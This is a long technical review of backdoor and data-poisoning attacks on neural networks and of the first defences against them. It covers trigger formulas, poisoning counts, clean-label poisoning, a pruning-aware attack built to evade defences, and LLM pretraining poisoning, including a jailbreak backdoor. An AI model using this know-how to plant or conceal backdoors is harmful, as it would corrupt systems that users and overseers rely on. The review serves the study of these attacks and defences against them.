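Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the complexity of modern networks. A network with millions of weights can memorise its whole training set, so it should also be able to memorise one extra image with a wrong label. A careful change to the weights would shift the boundary between classes only near that image.

Part of their argument is weak. They cite a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The theorem guarantees that some set of weights can produce almost any behaviour, but not that a set close to the published weights can. The evidence on memorisation is more relevant, though it too concerns networks trained from scratch.

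They also removed 25% or 50% of the filters from the face network, retrained what was left, and attacked it. From the smallest version to the full one, attack success rose by 28% and the system's accuracy by 13.3%. They conclude that complexity and vulnerability are probably closely linked, and that using simpler models would be an unattractive defence because accuracy suffers. But removing filters also made the network worse at recognising faces, so the attack may have done badly because the features were poor, not because the network had less spare capacity.

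A comparison from the following year suggests that size matters. In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), an unrelated group despite the shared surname, planted the same kind of backdoor in three image classifiers. It succeeded 50.3% of the time in VGG16, the largest, 37.6% in ResNet50 and 31.0% in MobileNet-V2, the smallest. Better features cannot explain the whole pattern, because the clean ResNet50 was more accurate than the clean VGG16 (76.2% compared with 73.4%), yet the backdoor succeeded less often in ResNet50 and reduced its accuracy more. The three networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The 2019 paper recommends small, accurate models as a precaution, which is almost the opposite of the advice from 2018.

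### The 2017 versions of the attack

The Lehigh group had published the basic idea a year earlier. *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang), a preprint dated 25 August 2017, called it a "logic bomb", after malicious code that waits for a condition before acting. *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang), a conference paper published later that year, used the word "backdoor".

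The attacker in both papers knows more than the 2018 attacker, because he has part of the data that the user will fine-tune on. Ji and colleagues thought this plausible in medicine, where training sets often mix public and private images. He trains a simple classifier on this data as a stand-in for the user's. For each weight, he then works out how much changing it would raise the stand-in's score for the label he wants and lower its scores for other labels. In the conference paper, he also uses the data to avoid changing weights that matter for other images. The 2018 attack replaced both the data and the stand-in with comparisons between features.

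The conference paper describes an attack on the same kind of skin-cancer system. According to its introduction, the attack could succeed up to 95% of the time while changing 4.27% of the weights by less than 0.001 each. With changes of that size, the success rate was only around 50% if the user retrained the whole system and about 45 points higher if she retrained only the classifier, so the 95% evidently refers to retraining only the classifier. With changes ten times as large, the attack succeeded every time, even after full retraining.

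The preprint describes a cruder way to protect other images: changing only weights that were already close to zero. Under full retraining, the attack succeeded about 52% of the time with changes of 0.00025 per weight and 100% with changes of 0.004. This system had only two classes, malignant and benign, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

The preprint also extended the attack from images to word embeddings. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, and many language programs used a downloaded one as their first step. The group altered the embeddings in a system for predicting diseases. The attack's success rate ranged from 54.5% to 93.9%, depending on the disease, the classifier and how much data the attacker held. Longer lists of numbers made the attack more effective and less disruptive to other cases, which was the group's first evidence for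 its complexity explanation. In one example, going from 50 numbers per word to 200 raised the success rate by 12.1 points.

### How much retraining is enough?

The 2018 attack let the attacker choose the answer but worked only on selected images. The 2019 paper on programmable trojans tried to combine that choice with a trigger that works on any image. The attacker trains an altered feature extractor, *F*, together with a generator, *G*, which turns any picture into a small patch. If the attacker makes a patch from a picture of a guinea pig and puts it on a picture of a bird, *F* should produce the features of a guinea pig.

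With the original classifier *C* on top, the two networks learn to minimise

(1 − *α*) *L*(*C*(*F*(*X*)), *Y*) + *α* *L*(*C*(*F*(*X* with patch *G*(*X*′))), *Y*′)

The first term keeps the network accurate on an ordinary image *X* with label *Y*. The second rewards it for outputting *Y*′, the label of the image *X*′ that the patch was made from. The constant *α* sets the balance between them. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's labels when he plants the backdoor. Once her system is in use, he can make a patch from an image of whatever he wants it to detect.

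The group tested this with a user who adapts the altered VGG16 to recognise five kinds of flower. When the user retrained only the fully connected layers, the resulting system classified 91.56% of ordinary flower images correctly, nearly the same as one built on the unaltered network. It gave the attacker's label to 38.15% of images with a patch, compared with 3.14% for the system built on the unaltered network. A patch that only scrambled the answers evenly would have produced that label about 20% of the time, so the attacker had some control over the answer, but not much.

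Retraining all the layers weakened the attack further. At the most accurate setting, the network classified 95.24% of ordinary flowers correctly and the attack success rate was 18.20%, having stayed between 17% and 29% during that retraining. The paper describes the attack as still effective. Its success rate is well above the 3.14% for an honestly trained network but close to what scrambled answers would produce, so the attacker may have kept only the ability to cause errors. More aggressive retraining removed the backdoor entirely but also lowered accuracy.

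Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) described a different attack in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker links the trigger to the features of a label that the published model does not yet have, such as a person it does not yet recognise. The backdoor has no effect until a user completes it by adding that person during her own fine-tuning. Of the four defences the researchers tried, only retraining earlier layers as well worked, and it could reduce accuracy somewhat.

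Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot with much more training, which adjusts all its weights. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted text in the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models as chatbots. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect afterwards. One of the three, which makes the model produce gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger, persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after safety training, which directly opposed that behaviour.

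## Poisoning the data while the victim does the training (December 2017)

Four months after BadNets, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) at the University of California, Berkeley, planted backdoors in networks that the victim trains. Their paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describes a company that admits employees by face recognition instead of badges, as Baidu already did in places. The company's own staff collect and label the photographs, and the company trains the network itself. The attacker slips a few labelled images into the training set. Later he puts on a particular pair of glasses, and the system identifies him as an employee with access to most rooms.

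The attacker is either an insider, such as a member of the data collection team, or an intruder. He doesn't know the architecture or the other training images, and he can't influence the training or edit the weights. But he chooses the labels on his own images, and the trainer in Gu and colleagues' attack relied mainly on mislabelled images.

### Were the earlier attacks hard to carry out?

Chen and colleagues knew of BadNets, *Neural Trojans* and the Trojaning Attack, and argued that all three assumed too much, because getting access to a company's model and changing it would be expensive. That is true for an outsider, but the user in BadNets gives the attacker access by hiring him, and the attacker in the Trojaning Attack downloads a public model for free.

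They also argued that such attacks might not carry over to a different model or survive retraining. This is a better objection, because Liu and colleagues computed their trigger for one network, and any backdoor that exists only in the weights disappears when the company trains a new network from scratch. The insider's images, however, stay in the dataset and can corrupt every network the company trains on it, whatever the architecture.

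Finally, they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to see the training data, because access is hard to get in industry. But a hired trainer receives the data as part of the job, and a member of the data collection team would presumably see some of it too. The experiments also gave the attacker an advantage. He never used the training images, but his own came from the same collection, so he had other pictures of the same people, prepared in the same way.

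Insiders can also find it hard to poison training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require changes to the training data "far from feasible" against working systems, because attackers often know little about the system and cannot alter the data behind a pretrained model. If a company buys a finished face recogniser, its staff have no training set to poison.

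The Berkeley networks also choose from a fixed list of people. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that face recognition in practice is commonly "open-set", meaning that it has to handle people who were not in the training data. They found that backdoor attacks designed for fixed lists performed poorly on open-set systems.

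### One face or a pair of glasses

Chen and colleagues used two kinds of trigger, which they called keys. The simpler one is a single photograph, for example of the attacker's face. The attacker makes several copies, changes every colour value in each copy by a random amount of up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and labels them all with the name of the employee he wants to impersonate. The copies look identical to the human eye. The noise simulates the small differences between cameras.

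The other kind is a pattern that works on anyone's face. The attacker takes photographs of various people, adds the pattern to each, and gives them all the target's name. To add a pattern *k* to a photograph *x*, he can blend the two:

blend(*k*, *x*) = *αk* + (1 − *α*)*x*

The blend ratio *α* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern. With *α* = 0.2, the blended pixel has a brightness of 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. With *α* = 0.02, it is 102, a change too small to notice. With *α* = 1, the pattern replaces the photograph.

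The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images, which someone might inspect, and a stronger one when he attacks. But he can't blend a cartoon into the whole image from a security camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses, which change only the pixels they cover. In the most practical version, the planted images contain hardly visible glasses, blended in at *α* = 0.2, and the attacker wears a solid pair.

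This hides the trigger but not the false label. Each planted image still carries another person's name, so a reviewer who looked through the photographs labeled as the target would find dozens that show someone else.

### What it took to fool the network

The photographs came from YouTube Aligned Face, a set of video frames. Removing people with fewer than 100 images left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The group divided these into separate sets for training, for making planted images and for testing, with ten test images per person. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recogniser, from scratch. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of test images correctly. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, a common precaution in real access systems.

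| Trigger | In the planted images | In the attack | Number planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Noisy copies | Original and new noisy copies | 5 | 100% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon | *α* = 0.02 | *α* = 0.2 | 115 | 83.00% |
| Random coloured dots | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.5 | 115 | 97.43% |
| Medium glasses, either pair | Solid | Solid | 57 | About 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | *α* = 0.2 | Solid | 57 | Over 90% |
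| Large black-framed glasses | *α* = 0.2 | Solid | 57 | 7.25% |
| Medium black-framed glasses | *α* = 0.2 | Solid | 115 | 22.13% |

The single-photograph attack worked in all ten trials, but this is the least surprising result. The group tested each network only on the chosen photograph and another 20 noisy copies of it, never on a new photograph of the same person, so the network only had to memorise one picture under a wrong name. An insider who can carry out this attack could perhaps also add his own photograph directly to the executive's file.

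The random dots worked well only when they were blended strongly into the image at the time of the attack. With the same 115 planted images, the success rate fell to 53.74% at *α* = 0.2 and to 1.83% at *α* = 0.1.

Faint black frames needed about ten times as many planted images as the purple sunglasses for similar success. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the frames covering a smaller area around the eyes. With 577 planted images, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time. Glasses other than the attacker's never set off the backdoor.

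With glasses as the trigger, clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so the company would not have noticed the attack. Accuracy fell the most, to 95.59%, with 1,154 images carrying the cartoon at *α* = 0.02. With the same number of images at *α* = 0.05, it was 97.22%. The fainter cartoon probably did more damage because, at 2% strength, the planted images are almost ordinary photographs with wrong names, and the network learned some of those names.

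### How small was the poisoned share?

Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of 600,000, or one in 10,500. A set of 115 images is 0.02%, and five images are less than 0.001%. The true shares are slightly higher because part of the collection was set aside for other uses.

Each training pass used only part of the training set, though. Some people had far more photographs than others, so the group drew 90 random images per person for every pass, or 115,470 in total. The group evidently chose its numbers as percentages of that total, since 57 images are 0.05% of it, 115 are 0.1%, 577 are 0.5% and 1,154 are 1%.

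These percentages are also misleading. The paper's appendix gives no special rule for planted images, so they presumably competed with the target's real photographs for the same 90 places. If the target has *M* real photographs and the attacker plants *n*, the average number of planted images in a pass is

90 × *n* / (*M* + *n*)

For a target with 450 photographs, roughly the average, 57 planted images would fill about 10 of the 90 places. They would again make up only 0.01% of the images in the pass, but 11% of those labeled as the target. Over 450 passes, the network would train on each planted image about 80 times. Even if planted images took all 90 places, they would make up only 0.08% of a pass, so the nominal 0.5% and 1% could never occur in training.

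The rule also makes people with fewer photographs easier to impersonate. For a target with only 100, the same 57 images would fill about 33 places, more than a third.

The percentage of poisoned data alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which retested several attacks. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the dataset size, success rates changed considerably and in no consistent direction.

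### Five friends in front of a camera

For a physical test, the Berkeley group photographed five friends in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses, from five angles in each pair, for 50 photographs in all. To test one person, the group planted the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, together with up to 180 images with faint glasses added digitally. None of the training data showed the test person's face.

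With the sunglasses, two of the five people passed as the target in every photograph after the attacker planted only 40 images. The other three never passed in every photograph, even with 200 planted images. Reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 planted images, at least one of each person's five photographs passed. Chen and colleagues considered this a severe threat, and one good angle might be enough for an intruder who can try repeatedly at an unattended door. But with only five photographs per person, each one changes that person's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the rates are very rough.

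In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues called these results mixed and ran a larger test, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven objects. The attacker again controlled only the data. Six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, generally worked as triggers more than 90% of the time. Earrings did worse because the networks paid little attention to the edge of the face.

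The attacks in this test required roughly 75 to 145 planted photographs, within the range that Chen and colleagues used. These made up 15% to 25% of the training data, a far larger share than in the Berkeley experiments, because the training set held only about 430 clean photographs.

### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues first considered detecting the poisoning by counting the images under each name, since the attack adds images to the target's name. In their data, the counts already varied so much that a few dozen extra images would not stand out.

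Next they tried an outlier detector, which averages all the training images pixel by pixel, measures how far each image is from that average, and discards the farthest 5%. It removed none of the planted images in the two attacks they tested, the single photograph and the faint glasses. The method is crude, since a face with faint glasses is still an ordinary face, and the detector does not check whether it belongs to the person named on the label. Defences that inspect training data more closely came later.

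The third defence assumes that the company has plenty of clean data from elsewhere. The group took VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million photographs, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned set. This helped against some triggers and not others:

- Five copies of a single photograph still worked every time.
- The cartoon needed 1,154 planted images to reach 92.70%.
- Random dots needed only 11 images to reach 99.86%, so the clean network made this attack easier.
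- Solid purple sunglasses reached 86.30% with 115 images and 93.13% with 230.
- Faint purple sunglasses needed 1,154 images to reach 95.12%.

It also gave no general protection against real glasses. With only 20 planted images, one of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph, although 200 had not been enough with DeepID.

In the *BackdoorBench* comparison of later defences, most easily removed the BadNets trigger but were much less effective against the blended trigger.

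### Poison Frogs: correct labels and no trigger

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that doesn't require the control over labels that the insider needed. The planted images look correctly labelled to a person, so an attacker could leave them on the web for a scraper to collect, and the victim's reviewers would approve the labels.

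In return, this attacker gives up the trigger. He chooses one image, the target *t*, for the network to misclassify. He also has to know the network and its weights, though not the training data. Shafahi and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable because so many people build on the same few published networks.

Suppose he wants the network to classify a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. He starts with a photograph of a dog, the base *b*, and computes the planted image

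*p* = argmin<sub>*x*</sub> ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖<sup>2</sup> + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖<sup>2</sup>

where *f* is the feature extractor. The first term makes the image's features resemble those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and *β* sets the balance. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the victim trains a classifier on the features, the boundary between dogs and fish has to move to put this odd dog on the correct side, and the target fish, which has almost the same features, usually moves with it.

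The group tested this on Inception with 900 photographs each of dogs and fish, retraining only the last layer. The attack succeeded with one planted image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. The setup made the attack easier, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so training could fit all of them, including the planted one.

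A single planted image failed when the victim retrained all the layers of a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes. In the group's example, with a planted frog and a target airplane, the early layers learned to extract frog-like features from the planted image, which separated it from the airplane again. The attacker then needed about 50 planted images, made from different base pictures, each with the target faintly blended in at up to 30%. Chen and colleagues used the same blending formula, but here the attacker doesn't have to blend anything into the image that the finished network receives. With this method, a bird passed as a dog about 60% of the time. In another test, where the attacker tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on random airplanes and 70% of the time on those the network was least sure about.

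Schwarzschild and colleagues retested the attack with 50 planted images. It succeeded 92% of the time under conditions close to the original, but only 51% when the victim used a more common training method and added flipped and cropped copies of the images. Against an architecture the attacker didn't know, it succeeded less than 20% of the time. If the victim's system received the target photograph flipped left to right, the rate was 7%. Some of the planted images were so distorted that a reviewer might well have rejected them.

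Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presented planted images designed for networks the attacker has not seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the approach to networks the victim trains from scratch.

Schwarzschild and colleagues call Poison Frogs a "triggerless" attack and distinguish it from a backdoor, because the attacker changes nothing at the time of the attack and the poisoning works on only one image. This suits an attacker who cannot add a trigger to the input, such as someone who wants a filter to block a competitor's email, which he cannot edit, or someone who must pass a guard who would make him take off his sunglasses.

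The single-photograph attack by Chen and colleagues is a borderline case, since it too works only on one picture and its near copies. Shafahi and colleagues noted that anyone who controls the labels can simply add the target to the training data with a wrong label and let the network memorise it. Chen and colleagues' attack does little more than this, using five noisy copies of the photograph.

### What the hired trainer could still do

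Together, the two papers showed that much of the BadNets scenario was unnecessary for an attack. The victim doesn't have to outsource anything or download a model. To plant a working trigger, the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture, see the rest of the data or control the training. A few dozen poisoned images can be enough, whereas Gu and colleagues poisoned 10% or more of the data in their digit tests. An attacker who knows the network and wants only one image misclassified doesn't need false labels either. Later papers treat other data suppliers as the attacker, including benchmark makers in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026).

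A trainer still has the advantage of being able to test the backdoor before delivering the model. The insider plants his images once and learns whether they worked only when he stands in front of the camera. With faint black frames and 57 planted images, he would almost certainly have failed to get in. A trainer would have seen the 7.25% success rate and could have planted more images, picked another trigger or changed the training settings.

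The trainer can also change the weights after training, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen the backdoor in their Swedish traffic-sign test, or change the loss function. Voth and colleagues made backdoors work in open-set face recognition by designing a new loss function, which an attacker who can only plant photographs in the training data could not introduce.

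## How the first defences inherited the two scenarios (2018–2019)

By the end of 2017, researchers had described two broad scenarios in which a user could end up with a corrupted network. She could get it from whoever had trained it, or train it herself on poisoned data. The first substantial defences usually assumed one of these scenarios, which determined what was available to the defender.

A user who gets a network from an untrusted supplier has the finished weights and some clean labelled examples, but can't afford to train a network from scratch. If she hired a trainer, she also has the training data she sent him, whereas a user who downloaded the network often has only a small dataset of her own. A victim of poisoning has the whole training set, including the bad examples, and can train on it again, but she has no set of examples she knows is clean.

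### Removing idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reused the BadNets scenario almost unchanged. Two of the three researchers had co-written BadNets. The trainer has the same control over the weights, and the user applies the same acceptance test. Other papers had considered weaker attackers, but the group thought a defence should face a strong one.

The defence builds on the observation in BadNets that some neurons in the traffic-sign network were active only when a sticker was present. The group found similar neurons in corrupted face and speech networks. If a neuron is inactive on clean inputs, the user can remove it without knowing the trigger.

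The defender runs her validation images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. At first nothing changes, because the removed neurons respond to neither clean images nor the trigger. Next the backdoor stops working while clean accuracy holds up. She stops removing neurons when clean accuracy also falls.

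In the experiments, the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. The user has no trigger to test with, so she can't see this drop and has to keep removing neurons until accuracy suffers. When removal stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for the face network, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

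### An attacker who expects pruning

The group then worked out how a trainer could defeat this defence. He trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, and trains what is left on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. He can't deliver this smaller network because the user specified the architecture, so he puts the removed neurons back and lowers their biases to keep them idle. When the user prunes the network, she removes these decoys first and leaves the backdoor in place.

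Against this attack, pruning the face network reduced its clean accuracy to below 23% before it weakened the backdoor. For the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

The other obvious defence is fine-tuning on clean data, as in *Neural Trojans*. It often fails against an ordinary backdoor because the backdoor relies on neurons that are idle on clean inputs, and training on those inputs hardly changes these neurons. A trainer can evade pruning by making the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task, but fine-tuning does change shared neurons and can therefore weaken the backdoor. In fine-pruning, the user therefore prunes the network and then fine-tunes it.

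| Network | Attack | No defence: clean accuracy / attack success | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Face | Expects pruning | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
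| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning was the user's best choice for speech and traffic signs, but fine-tuning alone did just as well for faces. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that fine-pruning is always the best choice.

In the traffic-sign attack, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, so the group defined attack success as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys. Attack success was still 28.8% after fine-pruning, which means that the network misread about 38% of signs with a sticker, compared with 13% of ordinary signs. A sticker also hides part of the sign, but in BadNets this lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor by only 8 points, so some of the backdoor had probably survived.

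Fine-tuning took a few minutes on the group's high-end GPUs, whereas training AlexNet from scratch could take six days. This suits a user who outsourced training because of its cost. But the group did not guarantee that the defence would work, and acknowledged that a trainer might find weights that fine-tuning would turn into another network with the same backdoor.

The threat model also allowed attacks that the experiments did not test. The three ordinary attacks all worked through poisoned data. Only the pruning-aware attack used the trainer's control over training and weights, and none of the experiments included a backdoor written entirely into the weights by hand.

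### Searching for the smallest trigger

Users apply fine-pruning to every network and never learn whether there was a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues set out to tell the user whether a network has a backdoor, identify the target label and reconstruct an approximate copy of the trigger. Their user has either outsourced the training or downloaded a model that someone altered, and has the network, correctly labelled samples and access to GPUs.

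Suppose a backdoor makes a network classify any sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Making the network classify every sign as a stop sign, a label with no backdoor, should take a much larger change to the images. The user can therefore search for the smallest change that gets every sign classified under each label, and check whether one label needs a suspiciously small change.

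A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image *x* gives

new *x* = (1 − *m*) ∘ *x* + *m* ∘ Δ

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This is the blending formula from the Berkeley attack with a separate blend ratio for each pixel. For each label *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, the user looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

Σ<sub>*x* in *X*</sub> *L*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>, *F*(new *x*)) + *λ*|*m*|

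Here *X* is her set of clean images and *F* is the network. The first term is small when the network gives the answer *y*<sub>*t*</sub> for the altered images. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two terms, and the procedure adjusts it so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

The user now has one trigger size per label and needs a rule for what counts as abnormally small. Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

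anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The rule flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose ten labels have trigger sizes of 12, 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74. The median is 61 and the MAD is 7, so the label with size 12 has an index of 49 / 10.4, or 4.7. The label with size 50 has an index of only 1.1.

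The group tested six corrupted networks, four made with the BadNets method and two supplied by the researchers behind the Trojaning Attack. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In a corrupted face network with 1,283 names, the cutoff of 2 also flagged 23 people who were not the attack's target. Under a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall that far below the median by chance, so this cutoff can produce many false alarms in a network with many labels, although the clean version of this one produced none.

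The recovered triggers resembled the originals in the BadNets networks. In the digit network, the attacker's square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered trigger covered 12 in the same corner. In the Trojaning Attack networks, the recovered triggers were in a different place and less than a sixth of the original size, but they still activated the backdoor.

A user who has recovered the trigger can retrain the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data (all of it for one small dataset), added the trigger to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained for one pass. Attack success fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Training on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in the four BadNets networks, but cut it to 10.9% and 0% in the two Trojaning Attack networks. They thought the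 Trojaning Attack was easier to undo because it depends on a few specific neurons.

They also tried the defence proposed in the Trojaning Attack paper, which looks for a label that dominates the network's errors. It consistently failed on one of their corrupted traffic-sign networks.

The search takes a lot of computing power, which is a problem for someone who outsourced training to save it. Checking all 1,283 names took 5.2 hours on one GPU, and a larger network with 2,622 names could take up to 17 days. A shortcut that drops unpromising names early reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

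### What the search assumed about the trigger

Neural Cleanse finds the kind of backdoor most common in the first attacks, and Wang and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker uses a different kind.

- **The trigger is small.** On German traffic signs, detection failed once a square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face network with 1,283 names.
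- **Few labels are targets.** An outlier has to differ from the majority. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs as targets, the anomaly index stopped being reliable, although the search still recovered the triggers.
- **Each target has one trigger.** When nine squares in different positions all led to the same label, one search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining dealt with all nine.
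- **The trigger works on any input.** If it affects only one class, the user has to search every pair of source and target labels. This worked for a single pair of digits. At 14.6 seconds per search, the 1.6 million pairs in the face network would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a faster method but did not evaluate it.

The last assumption does not cover all the attacks in BadNets, where the sticker made the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and was not meant to affect other signs. The all-to-all digit attack is an even bigger problem for Neural Cleanse, because every digit is a target and the trigger causes only one other digit to be misread as it.

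The formula also assumes that one fixed pattern in one fixed position works on every image. If the trigger changes from image to image, or is a property such as the weather in a photograph, the search has no such pattern to find.

### Cleaning the training set

Two defences from 2018 were meant for users who train on data from others. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) based its threat model on BadNets, except that the user, not the attacker, runs the training. The attacker knows the architecture and training method and can corrupt the data.

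She first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each image *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with a given label, she records *R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), the outputs of a late layer. She subtracts their average *R̄* and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary the most. Each image then gets the score

*τ*<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *R̄*) · *v*)<sup>2</sup>

The defender estimates the most images the attacker could have planted, discards one and a half times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new network on the rest.

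This works because the network has learned that the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so poisoned images produce unusual outputs in the late layers. The group proved that the method separates the two kinds of image if

‖*μ*<sub>clean</sub> − *μ*<sub>poisoned</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> ≥ 6*σ*<sup>2</sup> / *ε*

where the *μ*s are the average outputs, *σ*<sup>2</sup> is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. At 5%, the averages have to be about 11*σ* apart. At 1%, they have to be more than 24*σ* apart, so the guarantee is weakest for an attacker who needs only a few images.

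In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 labelled "bird". The attack succeeded 74.2% of the time. The method missed 57 of the poisoned images, but after retraining the success rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without any poisoned images. The method also removed about 180 clean bird images, with no loss of accuracy.

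*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the defence did much worse against poisoned images that carry no visible trigger and look correctly labelled. The defence was given the class to examine and could discard 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it discarded none of the poisoned images.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training on the suspect data. They record the activity of the last hidden layer for every training image, reduce it to ten numbers, and split the images of each label into two clusters. The network may classify both a real 7 and a 6 with a trigger as "7", but it processes them differently, so they should fall into different clusters.

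The clustering method always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the user still has to decide whether one is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the images left out. If the network mostly gives them their assigned label, they are probably labelled correctly, but if it mostly gives them some other label, they probably belong to that other class.

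On MNIST digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The defence has trouble with subtler triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

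### Why one user can't borrow the other's defence

| | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labelled examples | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The poisoned training set | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Training from scratch | No | No | Twice | At least once |
| What the user gets | A repaired network | A verdict, a likely trigger and a repaired network | A cleaned dataset and a new network | A list of suspect examples and a repaired network |

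Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned examples in a training set. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training set. A user who outsourced training has only her original, clean data, which contains no triggered examples to form a cluster when she runs it through the returned network. Both methods also require her to train a network on her own data, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need the trainer.

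Chen and colleagues count people who take pretrained models from a catalogue among those at risk, but their method can't help them unless the publisher also releases the actual training data. This restriction persists in later work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies spectral signatures to models that process computer code, still begins by training on the whole suspect dataset.

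Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse were nevertheless both tested on copies of the BadNets attack, which was possible because most of the BadNets experiments need only poisoned data. A good result against BadNets is therefore little evidence of which of the two attackers a defence can stop.

### A government programme for finished models

The largest effort to detect backdoors, the TrojAI programme, dealt mostly with bought models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the aim is to detect attacks "in a completed AI system" before anyone uses it. In 2020, Johns Hopkins APL, one of the organisations that tested the detectors, wrote that attackers could exploit people who buy expensive models from third parties and people who train their own on data from elsewhere.

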